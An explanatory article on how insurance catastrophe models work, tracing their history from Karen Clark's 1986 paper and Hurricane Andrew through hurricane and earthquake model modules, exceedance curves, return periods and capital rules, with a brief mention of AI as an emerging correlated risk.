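# Insurance catastrophe models and what they can teach about measuring AI risk

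## Why insurers began to simulate disasters

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters and estimates the losses they would cause to a set of insured assets, such as every house one company covers in Florida. Insurers run these models to set prices, decide how much business to accept in one area, and work out how much money they need in reserve for a very bad year. The first commercial model, for hurricanes, went on sale in the United States in 1987. Vendors now also sell models of earthquakes, floods, terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics.

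Insurers usually price a risk by looking at past claims. This works for car accidents, which happen every day, but works badly for a disaster that may strike a given city once in a century. Catastrophe models are designed for such rare disasters, but few insurers thought they needed one until Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992.

### Pooling, and where it fails

An insurance policyholder pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses. Under most policies, the policyholder bears the first part of a loss, up to an amount called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest, up to a limit. With a $1,000 deductible and a $200,000 limit, a $50,000 roof repair costs the insurer $49,000, and the loss of a $300,000 house costs it $200,000. An insurer that owes more than it owns is insolvent and may be unable to pay all of its customers' claims.

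Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 drivers, each with an independent 5% chance of making a claim in a given year. The insurer should expect 500 claims. The standard deviation is about 22, so in roughly 19 years out of 20 the count will fall between 455 and 545. The insurer can charge each driver a share of the expected cost, add something for expenses, and keep a small reserve for the worse years. With more drivers, the total would vary even less relative to its size.

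If 10,000 houses on one stretch of coast each have a 1% chance per year of destruction, always by the same hurricane, the average loss is 100 houses a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, and pays for all 10,000 houses in the other. Insuring more houses on the same coast only makes the loss in the bad year larger. If each policy's annual loss has variance σ², and any two policies' losses have correlation ρ, then the variance of the average loss across n policies is σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ². As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second grows towards ρσ², so adding customers cannot remove it. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for this build-up of policies exposed to the same event.

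Accumulation costs insurers money even in years without a disaster, because they must hold capital to cover the losses that could come at once. *Federal Reinsurance for Disasters* (Torregrosa 2002), a study for the US Congress, compares two imaginary insurers that each face average losses of $1 million a year. The first covers fires, which cost $0.8 million and $1.2 million in alternate years, so it needs about $200,000 of capital beyond its premiums. The second covers a hurricane that costs $100 million once in a hundred years, so it needs $99 million. The investors who supply this capital want compensation for the tax that the insurer pays on its investment income. Torregrosa put this at 2% of the capital per year, which is $4,000 for the fire insurer and $1.98 million for the hurricane insurer. The hurricane insurer therefore has to charge nearly $3 million a year, while the fire insurer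 charges just over $1 million for the same expected loss.

Reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy against their own large losses, brings this cost down. A reinsurer that covers Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes is unlikely to pay for both in one year, so the same capital can back both. But to decide what to charge for hurricane coverage and how many Florida insurers it can afford to cover, the reinsurer still needs some idea of how large the rare loss could be and how often to expect it.

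### Guessing at hurricanes

Nineteenth-century fire insurers avoided insuring too much property in one area by sticking a pin in a map for each policy they sold and selling no more where the pins were too close together. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for the modelling firm AIR, report that insurers began doing the same for windstorms in the 1930s but had mostly stopped by the 1960s and 1970s. The work was slow, and no catastrophe had been large enough to make it seem worthwhile.

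The methods that replaced the pins were cruder in some ways. Insurers estimated their possible hurricane losses from the premiums they collected in an area, although Post points out that premiums had not kept up with the growth in property. Underwriters might also treat an arbitrary percentage of the total insured value in a region as the worst plausible loss, according to Business Insurance's *Hurricane Andrew impacted how industry models catastrophe risks*. Reinsurers knew even less about where the buildings stood, because they worked from totals for whole states. One broker told Business Insurance in *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that county figures would have seemed "crazy granular" at the time.

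Recent history also gave insurers false reassurance. Few hurricanes struck Florida in the 1970s and 1980s, but the value of insured coastal property there rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993 (Lecomte and Gahagan 1998, *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida*). In 1989 Hurricane Hugo struck South Carolina and cost insurers a record $4.2 billion. The storm was severe, but its strongest winds missed Charleston and crossed a thinly populated shore. Insurers still took the loss as a guide to what a big hurricane costs. Karen Clark, the founder of AIR, recalled in PropertyCasualty360 that Hugo made companies more complacent, and that even afterward they put the worst-case loss for the whole market at $7 billion.

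Clark had been arguing against this kind of reasoning for some years. In the mid-1980s Clark worked for the insurer Commercial Union, which wanted to know the most it could lose to a hurricane, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2012). The answer became a paper for actuaries, *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986). Clark objected to relying on past losses because the country keeps changing. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. Some estimates for a repeat in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion, because the area had far more people and buildings by then.

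Weather records stay useful longer than loss records because a storm's pressure and track do not depend on how many houses it hits. Clark had good data on most of the 113 hurricanes that made landfall in the United States between 1900 and 1985. The paper used this data to simulate 2,000 years of storms and ran those storms over present-day property. Don Friedman, a scientist at Travelers Insurance, had already been replaying historical storms over modern property on a computer since the late 1960s. The history *Foundation and Development of Natural Catastrophe Modeling* calls Friedman arguably the field's chief pioneer. But Friedman's simulations covered a limited number of events and gave a poor sense of how likely each loss was.

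### Hurricane Andrew

Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987. Five years later it had about 30 clients, mostly reinsurers in London. On the morning of August 24, 1992, Hurricane Andrew came ashore near Homestead, about 20 miles south of downtown Miami. AIR ran the storm through its model and within hours faxed its clients an estimate of about $13 billion in insured losses.

Clients' reactions to the estimate ranged from "skepticism to outrage", an AIR executive later told Business Insurance. One client bet Clark five pounds that the storm would cost no more than $6 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *30 Years After Hurricane Andrew, Karen Clark Affirmed Her Models* (2022). In the same article, Clark admitted that the firm had its own doubts as it sent the faxes. Most of the industry expected $4 billion to $5 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Can the Florida Insurance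 Market Withstand a $100B Repeat of Hurricane Andrew?* (2022). The real figure, about $15.5 billion, took more than six months to become clear.

Florida's home insurers paid out $10.10 in 1992 for every dollar of premium they took in. *The 30th Anniversary of Hurricane Andrew* (2022) calculates that those payouts exceeded all their Florida premiums from the previous ten years. At least 11 insurers became insolvent, though counts vary with the period and the definition of failure. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) gives a count of at least 16 across 1992 and 1993.

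Most of the failed companies were very small. Lecomte and Gahagan list nine that the storm bankrupted directly, and eight of those had held between $1.4 million and $4.4 million in surplus, the assets an insurer has beyond what it owes. Florida's guaranty fund pays the claims of insolvent insurers by charging the surviving ones. The failed companies left more than $400 million in unpaid claims, but the fund could normally raise only about $70 million. The state doubled the charge and let the fund borrow, and paying the charge bankrupted a tenth insurer.

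The industry has told the story of the fax ever since as the moment when catastrophe models proved themselves, and Andrew did show what the models could add. AIR and its clients both knew where the storm had landed and roughly how strong it was, but the industry's guess was too low by a factor of three, while AIR's estimate was within about 16%. AIR did better because it had estimated what stood in the storm's path and how much of it the wind would destroy. Clark told Insurance Journal that other people "weren't tabulating property values".

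But AIR made the estimate after landfall, so it didn't show how often such storms occur. Two models could have given the same estimate for Andrew even if a loss of that size occurred every 20 years in one and every 100 years in the other. Insurers would need to collect about $775 million a year for such storms under the first model, but only $155 million under the second. An insurer setting next year's premiums needs to know which frequency is right, and can hardly learn that from a single hurricane.

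Before Andrew, AIR's set of simulated hurricanes already contained Florida storms with insured losses above $40 billion, and Churney and Ma say that Andrew fell well within the firm's expectations. AIR deserves credit for this, since few others thought such losses possible. But it is weak evidence for the model's frequencies, because a storm will seldom contradict a model that allows for losses anywhere from zero to $40 billion.

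Even at estimating damage, the model may have been slightly less accurate than the match suggests. Clark insisted in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, in November 1992, that Andrew was a Category 4 hurricane and that the press was wrong to call it a Category 5. Ten years later the National Hurricane Center concluded that the winds had been about 20 miles per hour faster than it first estimated, and raised the storm to Category 5. If AIR's run used the lower wind speeds, some other part of the calculation was probably too high and offset the error. Investigators also found that building code violations had added to the losses. The accounts of the fax, which come mainly from AIR and its founder, differ slightly on whether $13 billion was the most that Andrew might cost or a figure it might exceed.

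Clark's own 1986 paper is a better guide to how much the episode shows about the model. Clark warned that a single storm involves too much chance for a model to match its losses exactly, and that the model was meant to estimate long-run average costs. For those averages, Clark wrote, there were "no actual data to compare to the model output". By the same reasoning, a close estimate for one storm does not establish that the model is right, just as a small error would not have refuted it. In 1998, Lecomte and Gahagan still called the models "unproven" and expected the next major hurricanes to test them.

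### The modelling firms

Insurers adopted the models without waiting for that test, and reinsurers did so first. Within two years of Andrew, investors had set up eight new catastrophe reinsurers in Bermuda. These companies had no claims history of their own, but they could use the models to set prices. Insurers that sell directly to the public were slower. Grossi, Dong and Boissonnade (2008), in *Evolution of Earthquake Risk Modeling*, estimate that only 10% to 12% of property insurers used catastrophe models in March 1994, a year and a half after Andrew. In January of that year, the Northridge earthquake had struck Los Angeles along a fault that nobody had mapped, and it cost insurers 28 times the earthquake premiums they had collected the year before. By 2008 about 90% of insurers used the models.

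Three firms came to supply most catastrophe models. AIR was the oldest. Risk Management Solutions, or RMS, began at Stanford University in 1988 with an earthquake model, and by 1999 it held half the market, according to a research report cited in Insurance Journal (2002). EQECAT, which BusinessMirror dates to 1994, grew out of EQE, an engineering and risk consultancy from the 1980s. Clark sold AIR in 2002 and later started a competitor, Karen Clark & Company. AIR is now part of the data company Verisk, and RMS belongs to Moody's.

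The models soon affected policyholders. In early 1993, 39 insurers told Florida that they planned to cancel or not renew 844,433 policies. Lecomte and Gahagan give several reasons, including that reinsurance was scarce, that Andrew had caused large losses, and that insurers had learned from catastrophe models how much more they could lose. The state temporarily barred insurers from cancelling home policies, and in 1995 it created a commission to vet the hurricane models they used to justify their rates.

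Insurers tend to exclude new kinds of risk until they have some way to assess them. Torregrosa describes this happening with terrorism. Before September 2001 most policies neither named it nor excluded it, and after the attacks insurers began to exclude it. AI now presents a similar difficulty. Many businesses depend on the same few AI systems, so a single fault or misuse could bring claims from many policyholders at once, and there is little claims history to show how often that might happen or how much it would cost. Some insurers and researchers have called for catastrophe models of AI. Clark had almost no useful loss data but could at least start from 86 years of storms. It is much less clear what a catastrophe model of AI could start from, or how far anyone should trust its results.

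## How a catastrophe model turns a hazard into an insured loss

A catastrophe model estimates an insurer's losses in four steps. The hazard module simulates disasters and calculates how strong each would be at every address. The exposure module matches those addresses to the insurer's records of the buildings there. The vulnerability module estimates the damage to each building, and the financial module applies the terms of each policy to work out what the insurer owes. The modelling firm builds the hazard, vulnerability and financial modules, while the insurer supplies the exposure data.

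Florida's hurricane models are good examples because firms must describe them in detail to the state commission that vets them. The state paid for one of these models, and Florida International University's *The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model* (2025) gives an overview of it. Karen Clark & Company (2023) described version 4.0 of its own model to the commission, which certified version 5.0 in 2025.

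Some of the numbers in these models are measurements, such as the position of a past storm. Others come from a curve that modellers fitted to measurements, and others rest on the modellers' judgement. A loss estimate may be printed to the nearest dollar, but a reader can't tell from it how much judgement was involved.

### Simulating the storms

The event set is the model's list of simulated disasters, each with an annual frequency. Heitfield (2026), in *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, examined seven models that Florida had approved for use in 2021. All seven build their event sets from HURDAT, a US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) database of the tracks and strength of Atlantic storms since the 1850s. By KCC's count, only about 70 of the hurricanes on record made landfall in Florida. A town that none of them struck may have been missed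 by chance, so the historical storms alone are a poor guide to the risk in any one place.

Modellers therefore use the record to generate many more storms. KCC's event set has more than 80,000 hurricanes, of which more than 30,000 affect Florida. RMS extended HURDAT statistically to 100,000 years of storms. *The spatially variable effects of mangroves on flood depths and losses* (2025) uses the RMS set to study Collier County, on Florida's southwest coast. The set includes 3,966 storms that affect the county, or about one every 25 years.

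The public model simulates each storm starting over the open sea. It picks a real storm from HURDAT and starts a new one near where the real storm was 36 hours before it entered a zone around Florida. As the new storm moves, the program draws random changes in its speed, direction and intensity from those recorded in HURDAT. The odds of each change depend on the storm's location and the time of the season, according to Florida International University's *The Empirical Probability Distribution Generator (GENPDF)*. The storm weakens over land, and if it returns to the sea, the program resumes drawing random changes in intensity. The storm ends when it leaves the area or when the pressure at its centre rises above 1,011 millibars, which is close to normal air pressure.

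The program reuses the historical starting points, with new random changes each time, until it has simulated more than 60,000 years of storms. The landfall frequency for a stretch of coast is the number of simulated storms that cross it divided by the number of simulated years. If 600 storms cross a stretch in 60,000 years, the frequency is one storm every 100 years on average.

KCC instead defines its storms by where and how they reach the coast. It divides the coast into regions where hurricanes should behave alike, and fits a Pareto distribution, a curve often used for rare extremes, to the peak winds of past landfalls in each region. It then smooths the results so that the risk does not jump at regional borders. Each landfall point gets three tracks. One follows the average angle at which past storms crossed that part of the coast, and the other two are one standard deviation to either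 side. KCC chose this method over random draws so that no town would get too many or too few storms by chance, and to avoid tying the simulated storms too closely to those of the last 100 years.

The public model follows the record more closely, so it is more likely to reproduce chance patterns in it. KCC's method smooths out those patterns, but it could also smooth out a real difference between two neighbouring places. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) requires both models' simulated landfall frequencies to be consistent with the observed ones on each segment of coast, and the modeller must justify any difference.

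Researchers are still developing other ways to generate tracks. Nakamura and Lall (2026) join segments of real tracks and let wind speed influence which segment comes next. They warn that the historical record is short and has few storms in any one place, especially the rare, intense landfalls that cause most insured losses. Simulating more years fills gaps between past storms, but it adds no new observations of the climate.

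### From a storm to the wind at one address

To calculate the wind at a house, the model uses the storm's central pressure and size as well as its track. Air spirals in towards the low pressure at a hurricane's centre, so a lower central pressure usually means stronger winds. The winds are strongest in a ring around the centre. The ring's radius, called the radius of maximum winds, affects how many towns the strongest winds hit.

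The public model describes the pressure at a distance r from the centre with a standard formula:

p(r) = p_c + (p_n − p_c) · exp(−(R/r)^B)

Here p_c is the central pressure, p_n is the normal pressure outside the storm, and R is the radius of maximum winds. B sets how sharply the pressure changes near R, and a higher B gives stronger peak winds. The model draws R from a gamma distribution that its builders fitted to past storms. It calculates B from a regression equation and adds a random error.

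KCC uses peak wind speed where the public model uses central pressure. It calculates the radius from the peak wind V and the latitude:

R = C₁ · exp(C₂·V + C₃·latitude)

Stronger storms generally have a smaller radius. Real storms do not follow the formula exactly, so KCC adds a random deviation drawn from the differences between the formula and recorded storms.

More than one curve can fit the same few dozen storms reasonably well. Oxenyuk, Gulati and colleagues (2023) looked for improvements to the curves in an earlier version of the public model. In *Distribution Fits for Various Parameters in the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model*, they tried alternatives for the radius, the pressure profile and the number of hurricanes per year.

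Once the program has calculated the wind around the storm, it adjusts the result for each location. The public model starts with the ten-minute average wind and lowers it to account for trees and buildings upwind, which slow the air near the ground. It does this separately for each of eight wind directions, using land-cover maps with a resolution of about 90 metres. It then converts the average to a three-second gust, which is higher, and passes the peak gust to the vulnerability module. KCC uses the highest one-minute average instead. It calculates the wind every five minutes on a grid of one-kilometre squares and stores the highest value for each square as the storm's "footprint".

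KCC stores one footprint for each simulated storm, but two real storms with the same track, strength and size can produce different winds on the same street. *A Physically-Motivated Stochastic Model of Tropical Cyclone Dynamic Wind Fields* (Leduc and Kleiber, 2026) presents a statistical model of some of this variation. The model adds random departures to an average wind pattern, so it can generate many possible wind fields for one storm track.

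The hazard module's measured data come mostly from HURDAT and the land-cover maps. Even these measurements can be revised, as the official estimate of Andrew's winds was. Modellers fit the distributions of wind speed, radius and pressure profile. They use judgement to choose the type of curve, divide the coast into regions and decide how far to trust old records. According to Heitfield, some firms give less weight to older storms because they think the climate has changed since.

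### Recording what is insured

Suppose one of the simulated storms brings a gust of 120 miles per hour to a wooden house near the coast. To estimate the damage, the model also needs data about the house. The insurer's file should give the address, rebuilding cost, construction type, number of storeys, year of construction and policy terms. The public model uses the year of construction to infer which building code applied, and so whether to treat the house as weak, medium or strong.

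A house's expected loss can depend heavily on its exact address. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018) ran a catastrophe model on imaginary policies of equal value at 100,000 locations across Florida. One ZIP code contained 121 of them. The average annual loss from hurricane wind there, meaning the expected loss per year over all simulated events, was $157 per house, but individual houses ranged from $85 to $506. An insurer that recorded only the ZIP code and charged everyone the average would collect less than a third of the expected loss on the riskiest house.

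Expected flood losses vary even more over short distances. The Academy looked at 155 locations in another ZIP code, and the modeled expected loss from inland flooding was zero at 105 of them. The average was $219, and the highest was $9,927.

Models can fill in missing data. The public model has separate vulnerability curves for houses of unknown construction. If it has only a house's ZIP code, it takes an average of how much the ground slows the wind at the places in that ZIP code where people live. These substitutes may be adequate for a large and varied group of houses, but they can be badly wrong for one house. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology requires modellers to explain how they handle missing or contradictory building data.

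If an insurer records some houses as stronger than they are and others as weaker, the errors will partly offset each other across thousands of policies. But if it understates every rebuilding cost by 20%, the model will underestimate the damage from every storm in the event set by 20%, however good the meteorology is.

Anyone can check a building's address or year of construction, but its rebuilding cost is an estimate. When a building's details are unknown, the model relies on the modelers' assumptions about what is typical in the area.

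### Estimating the damage

The vulnerability module contains curves that give the damage ratio, the share of a building's value lost, at each wind speed. If the curve for the wooden house gives a damage ratio of 10% at 120 miles per hour, and the house would cost $400,000 to rebuild, the damage is $40,000. This is the ground-up loss, the total before any insurance terms apply.

The public model has more than 10,000 of these curves. They differ by construction, roof type, number of storeys, region and quality of building, with separate curves for the structure, the contents and the cost of living elsewhere during repairs. Its engineers produce them by simulating the damage to typical houses piece by piece:

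1. The program gives each door, window, roof panel and roof-to-wall connection a random strength, and compares that strength with the force of the wind and the impact of flying debris. It does this 5,000 times for each of eight wind directions, which gives 40,000 possible outcomes for one type of house at one wind speed.
2. It estimates the damage inside the house from the damage outside, because a broken window or a missing roof panel lets in rain.
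3. It estimates the damage to the contents, and the cost of living elsewhere, from the damage inside.
4. It converts all of this into repair costs and divides by the value of the home.

The engineers repeat the process at wind speeds from 50 to 250 miles per hour. This lets them make estimates for winds that no existing house in Florida has faced, but the estimates depend on how well they have guessed the strength of a typical roof or window.

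Claims data show what insurers paid. The public model's builders have 80,239 home insurance claims from Hurricane Andrew, averaging about $25,000, and 23,338 from Hurricane Erin, a much weaker storm in 1995, averaging about $2,000. But one insurer supplied all of the Andrew claims, so they reflect that company's customers and the way it settled claims. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology reviews how modellers deal with differences between insurers. For example, insurers use different thresholds for treating a house as a total loss, and they may disagree about how much to pay when wind and water both damaged a building. Lawyers and the adjusters whom policyholders hire can also raise the cost of a claim without any change in the damage.

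Modellers combine these sources in different proportions. KCC says its engineers' knowledge is the most important source for its curves. It also uses wind tunnel tests, surveys of damage after 20 hurricanes, and billions of dollars of claims. The claims and test results are measurements, and modellers can fit curves to them where there are enough. But modellers need judgement to decide how much weight to give each source, and to extend a curve to wind speeds or building types with few claims.

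Even a perfect curve would give only the average damage. The same wind can damage two houses with the same description very differently, perhaps because a branch broke a window in one of them. Modellers call this spread of losses around the average for a given event "secondary uncertainty". KCC assigns a probability to each level of damage, and each distribution includes some chance of no damage and some chance of total destruction. As the average damage ratio rises, the chance of no damage falls and the chance of total destruction rises. KCC based the shapes of these distributions on data because real losses do not simply cluster around the average.

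### Applying the insurance terms

The financial module turns damage into the amount that the insurer pays. Hurricane deductibles in Florida are usually 2% of the insured value, which is $8,000 for the $400,000 house. The calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the house | $400,000 |
| Damage ratio | 10% |
| Ground-up loss | $40,000 |
| Deductible | $8,000 |
| Insured loss | $32,000 |

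The module then applies the policy's limit, which is $400,000 here and so doesn't change the result. Some models also add an allowance for the rise in repair costs after a big disaster. The public model does this after subtracting the deductible and before applying the limit. If two insurers shared the policy equally, each would pay $16,000.

The deductible removes 20% of the loss in this example, but it can remove much more. In the American Academy of Actuaries' test, a 2% deductible removed 20% of expected hurricane wind losses in Monroe County, which includes the exposed Florida Keys. In inland Orange County, it removed 73%, because winds there are weaker and more of the losses are small.

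Deductibles can also magnify errors in the exposure data. Suppose the insurer's file lists the $400,000 house at $320,000. The model would estimate damage of $32,000, subtract a deductible of $6,400, and arrive at an insured loss of $25,600. But the repairs would still cost $40,000, so the insurer would pay $33,600. A 20% error in the house's value would make the loss estimate 24% too low.

The model repeats the calculation for every policy that the storm affects. Suppose that the insurer covers 8,100 houses in the storm's path:

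| Location | Houses | Value of each | Damage ratio | Damage to each | Deductible | Insured loss on each | Total insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beachfront | 100 | $500,000 | 40% | $200,000 | $10,000 | $190,000 | $19 million |
| Near the coast | 500 | $400,000 | 10% | $40,000 | $8,000 | $32,000 | $16 million |
| Inland | 2,500 | $300,000 | 4% | $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $15 million |
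| Far inland | 5,000 | $250,000 | 1% | $2,500 | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |

The storm does $82.5 million of damage, and the insurer appears to owe $50 million. But the table gives every house in a group the same damage. In a real storm, one in ten of the houses far inland might lose 10% of its value while the rest escape damage. The average damage ratio would still be 1%. But 500 houses would now have $25,000 of damage each, and the insurer would owe $20,000 on each after the deductible, or $10 million. The insured loss would rise to $60 million, although the total damage would be the same. This is why models apply the deductible to the whole range of possible damage, not just to the average. Limits have the opposite effect. If some losses are high enough to reach the limit, a wider spread reduces what the insurer can expect to pay.

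The model applies reinsurance last because it usually covers an insurer's total loss from an event, not the loss on each house. Reinsurers often sell this cover in layers. Suppose one layer pays all of the loss between $20 million and $40 million, and a higher layer pays 75% of the loss between $40 million and $80 million. For a loss of $60 million, the lower layer pays $20 million and the higher layer pays $15 million. The insurer keeps the remaining $25 million.

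These totals fill one row of the event loss table, which lists the loss from every event in the set. If this storm occurs once in a simulation of 60,000 years, its row looks like this:

| Event | Annual frequency | Ground-up loss | Insured loss before reinsurance | Loss after reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm 4,127 | 1 in 60,000 | $82.5 million | $60 million | $25 million |

An insurer can find its average annual loss by multiplying each event's frequency by its loss and adding up the results:

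average annual loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Storm 4,127 adds $60 million ÷ 60,000, or $1,000 a year, to the average annual loss before reinsurance. Insurers also use the table to build the exceedance probability curve, which shows how likely they are to lose more than any given amount in a year.

Many event loss tables also include a standard deviation for each loss. Calculating it requires an assumption about how strongly the losses on different houses vary together. Suppose the loss on each of the 500 houses near the coast has a standard deviation of $60,000. If the losses vary independently, the standard deviation of their total is only about $1.3 million. If all the houses do better or worse than expected together, perhaps because one builder used the same weak roof fastenings in all of them, the standard deviation is $30 million. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the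 difference matters a great deal to a reinsurer that covers only the worst outcomes.

The financial module involves less guesswork than the others because the insurer can read deductibles, limits and reinsurance terms from its contracts. The main exceptions are how losses vary together and how much repair costs rise after a disaster, which modellers have to estimate from a small number of past events.

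### Replacing the hurricane with an earthquake

Earthquake models have the same structure, but the hazard module uses different science. The event set begins with a map of faults, the fractures along which blocks of rock slip past each other. Geologists can measure how fast the two sides move relative to each other. If that rate is 20 millimetres a year, and a large earthquake releases four metres of built-up movement, the fault should produce such an earthquake about every 200 years.

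Modellers also need to include smaller earthquakes, and earthquakes on faults that nobody has mapped, as happened at Northridge in 1994. For these they usually use a pattern that seismologists have found in earthquake records:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes per year of at least magnitude M, and modellers fit the constants a and b to each region's records. The value of b is usually close to 1, so each one-point increase in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. A region with one earthquake of magnitude 5 or more each year would have one of magnitude 6 or more every ten years and one of magnitude 7 or more every hundred years.

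For an earthquake, a ground-motion equation takes the place of the wind field. It estimates how hard the ground shakes at an address from the earthquake's magnitude, the distance to the fault and the type of soil. Seismologists fit these equations to instrument recordings of past earthquakes. The actual shaking can easily be double or half what the equation predicts, so the model adds a random error to each estimate. An earthquake may also cause losses by starting fires, which Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe* includes among the measures of the earthquake's intensity.

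An earthquake model uses much the same exposure data as a hurricane model, but different details matter. A heavy brick building may withstand wind that would destroy a light wooden house, but collapse in an earthquake that the house survives. The vulnerability curves relate damage to shaking instead of wind, so engineers have to build them from separate tests and claims. The financial module works as before but applies the terms of the earthquake policies.

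Modellers can measure how a fault moves and how strongly the ground shook in past earthquakes, and they can fit equations that relate shaking to magnitude and distance. But they often have to use judgement to estimate the largest earthquake a fault can produce and to decide whether neighbouring faults could break together in a larger one. Large earthquakes on the same fault may be centuries apart, so the instrument records for many faults contain none.

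## Exceedance curves, return periods and capital rules

An event loss table can have tens of thousands of rows. The exceedance probability curve condenses them into the chance of losing more than any given amount in a year. Insurers use the curve to decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance to buy, and regulators use points on it to set insurers' minimum capital.

### From the event table to the curve

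Suppose an event set contains only five events:

| Event | Annual rate | Loss | Rate × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | $1,000 million | $2.0 million |
| B | 0.003 | $600 million | $1.8 million |
| C | 0.005 | $400 million | $2.0 million |
| D | 0.02 | $100 million | $2.0 million |
| E | 0.07 | $20 million | $1.4 million |

The last column adds up to the average annual loss, $9.2 million. An insurer needs this figure to set premiums but can learn little from it about the worst years.

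To build the curve, the insurer sorts the events from the largest loss to the smallest and adds up their rates. Events A and B both cost at least $600 million, and their combined rate is 0.002 + 0.003 = 0.005 a year. This rate is the average number of such events per year. It is not quite a probability, because two of them could happen in the same year. If events strike independently and at a constant rate, as modellers commonly assume, the chance of a year with none is exp(−rate). The chance of at least one is therefore:

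exceedance probability = 1 − exp(−rate)

A rate of 0.005 gives a probability of 0.499%. The return period is the inverse of this probability, or about 200 years. The same steps give the rest of the curve:

| Loss of at least | Combined rate | Annual probability | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 million | 0.002 | 0.20% | about 500 years |
| $600 million | 0.005 | 0.50% | about 200 years |
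| $400 million | 0.010 | 1.00% | about 100 years |
| $100 million | 0.030 | 2.96% | about 34 years |
| $20 million | 0.100 | 9.52% | about 10.5 years |

An event's annual rate is almost equal to its probability of happening in a given year if the event is rare, but the two differ more for common events. For example, an event with a rate of one per year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a given year.

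Some models simulate whole years instead of assigning a rate to each event, so the insurer can get the curve by ranking the years by loss. In an example from Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals Combining Loss Metrics*, the 40th largest loss in 10,000 simulated years has an exceedance probability of 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%, which makes it the 250-year loss.

The table above shows what modellers call the occurrence curve, which gives the probability that the largest single event in a year reaches a given cost. They use a separate aggregate curve for the year's total. No single event in the example costs between $100 million and $400 million, so the chance that the largest event costs at least $120 million is 1.00%. But a year with both D and E costs $120 million in total, and a year in which D happens twice costs $200 million. These combinations raise the chance of a total of at least $120 million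 to 1.15%, or about 1 in 87 years.

The two curves are close here because the chance of two or more events in a year is below 0.5%. They differ more when losses are frequent. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a paper for actuaries, simulates ten years with ten losses in each. The highest yearly total is 7,092, more than twice the largest single loss of 3,331. An insurer needs the occurrence curve when it buys reinsurance that covers one event at a time, and the aggregate curve when it buys cover for its total losses over the year.

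Real curves can be fairly flat in the tail. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Bermuda Insurance PC Market Stress Testing 2023 Report* (2024) gives the modelled loss from an Atlantic hurricane, averaged across Bermuda's insurers and before their own reinsurance, as $930 million at a return period of 50 years and $1.76 billion at 1,000 years. The second loss is 20 times rarer but less than twice as large. One possible reason is that policy limits cap what an insurer can owe.

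### What a return period means

A 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance of happening in any one year. If years are independent, the chance is the same in the year after such a loss. People often misread the term to mean that the loss happens once every 200 years, so that an insurer that has just suffered one is safe for a long time.

The probability of at least one such loss in n years is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 5% over ten years, 14% over 30 years and 63% over 200 years. The average wait is 200 years, but half of all waits would last 139 years or less, because a few very long waits pull the average up.

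A 1,000-year return period describes risk under present or near-term conditions, not over the next thousand years. Verisk's models of storms and other atmospheric perils represent the climate of roughly the next ten years, according to the company's *Modeling Extreme Event Risk*. A 10,000-year simulation is better understood as 10,000 versions of next year, all with today's buildings and policies. If the insurer sells twice as many policies in Miami, its 200-year loss will rise even though hurricanes are no more common.

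A return period describes the loss to a particular set of policies, not the disaster itself. A storm that causes a 1-in-200-year loss for an insurer with all its customers in Tampa might cause a 1-in-10-year loss for a global reinsurer.

Losses at a given return period also do not add up across perils. Suppose an insurer has a 100-year hurricane loss of $60 million and a 100-year earthquake loss of $80 million. If the two perils are independent, the insurer would very rarely suffer both losses in one year, so a total loss of $140 million normally has a return period much longer than 100 years.

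### Value at risk and tail value at risk

Value at risk is the loss that an insurer has only a given small chance of exceeding. The 99.5% value at risk over one year is the same thing as the 200-year loss. In the five-event example it is $600 million, if the insurer ranks losses as in the table. (With only five possible losses the curve falls in steps, and a strict definition would give $400 million, because the chance of losing more than that is just under 0.5%. In a real model, with thousands of events, the difference is usually negligible.)

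Tail value at risk, which some regulators call expected shortfall, is the average loss in the years beyond that point. In the example, those are the years with event A or B:

(0.002 × $1,000 million + 0.003 × $600 million) ÷ 0.005 = $760 million

Now suppose event A would cost $5,000 million instead of $1,000 million. The 99.5% value at risk is still $600 million, because the chance of losing at least that much has not changed. The tail value at risk rises to $2,360 million. An insurer with $600 million of capital would fail after event A in either case, but the larger loss would leave its customers with far more in unpaid claims.

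Value at risk can be zero even when a large loss is possible, if the loss is rare enough. Suppose each of two insurers has a 0.4% chance of losing $100 million, and otherwise loses nothing. Each has a 99.5% value at risk of zero. If they merge, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss is about 0.8%, so the merged company's value at risk is $100 million. By this measure, pooling the risks has increased the total risk. The 99.5% tail value at risk is $80 million for each insurer and about $100 million for the merged company, which correctly shows that the merged company needs less capital than the two insurers did separately.

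Tail value at risk is hard to estimate because it depends on losses from the very largest events, for which modellers have the least data. Even the 200-year loss has a wide statistical error, because modellers estimate it from much shorter records.

### Capital rules

Solvency II, the European Union's directive for insurers, sets an insurer's capital requirement at the 99.5% value at risk of its own funds over one year (Article 101, reproduced in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*). Own funds are roughly what the insurer owns minus what it owes. The calculation covers existing policies and those the insurer expects to sell in the next 12 months, and it takes reinsurance into account.

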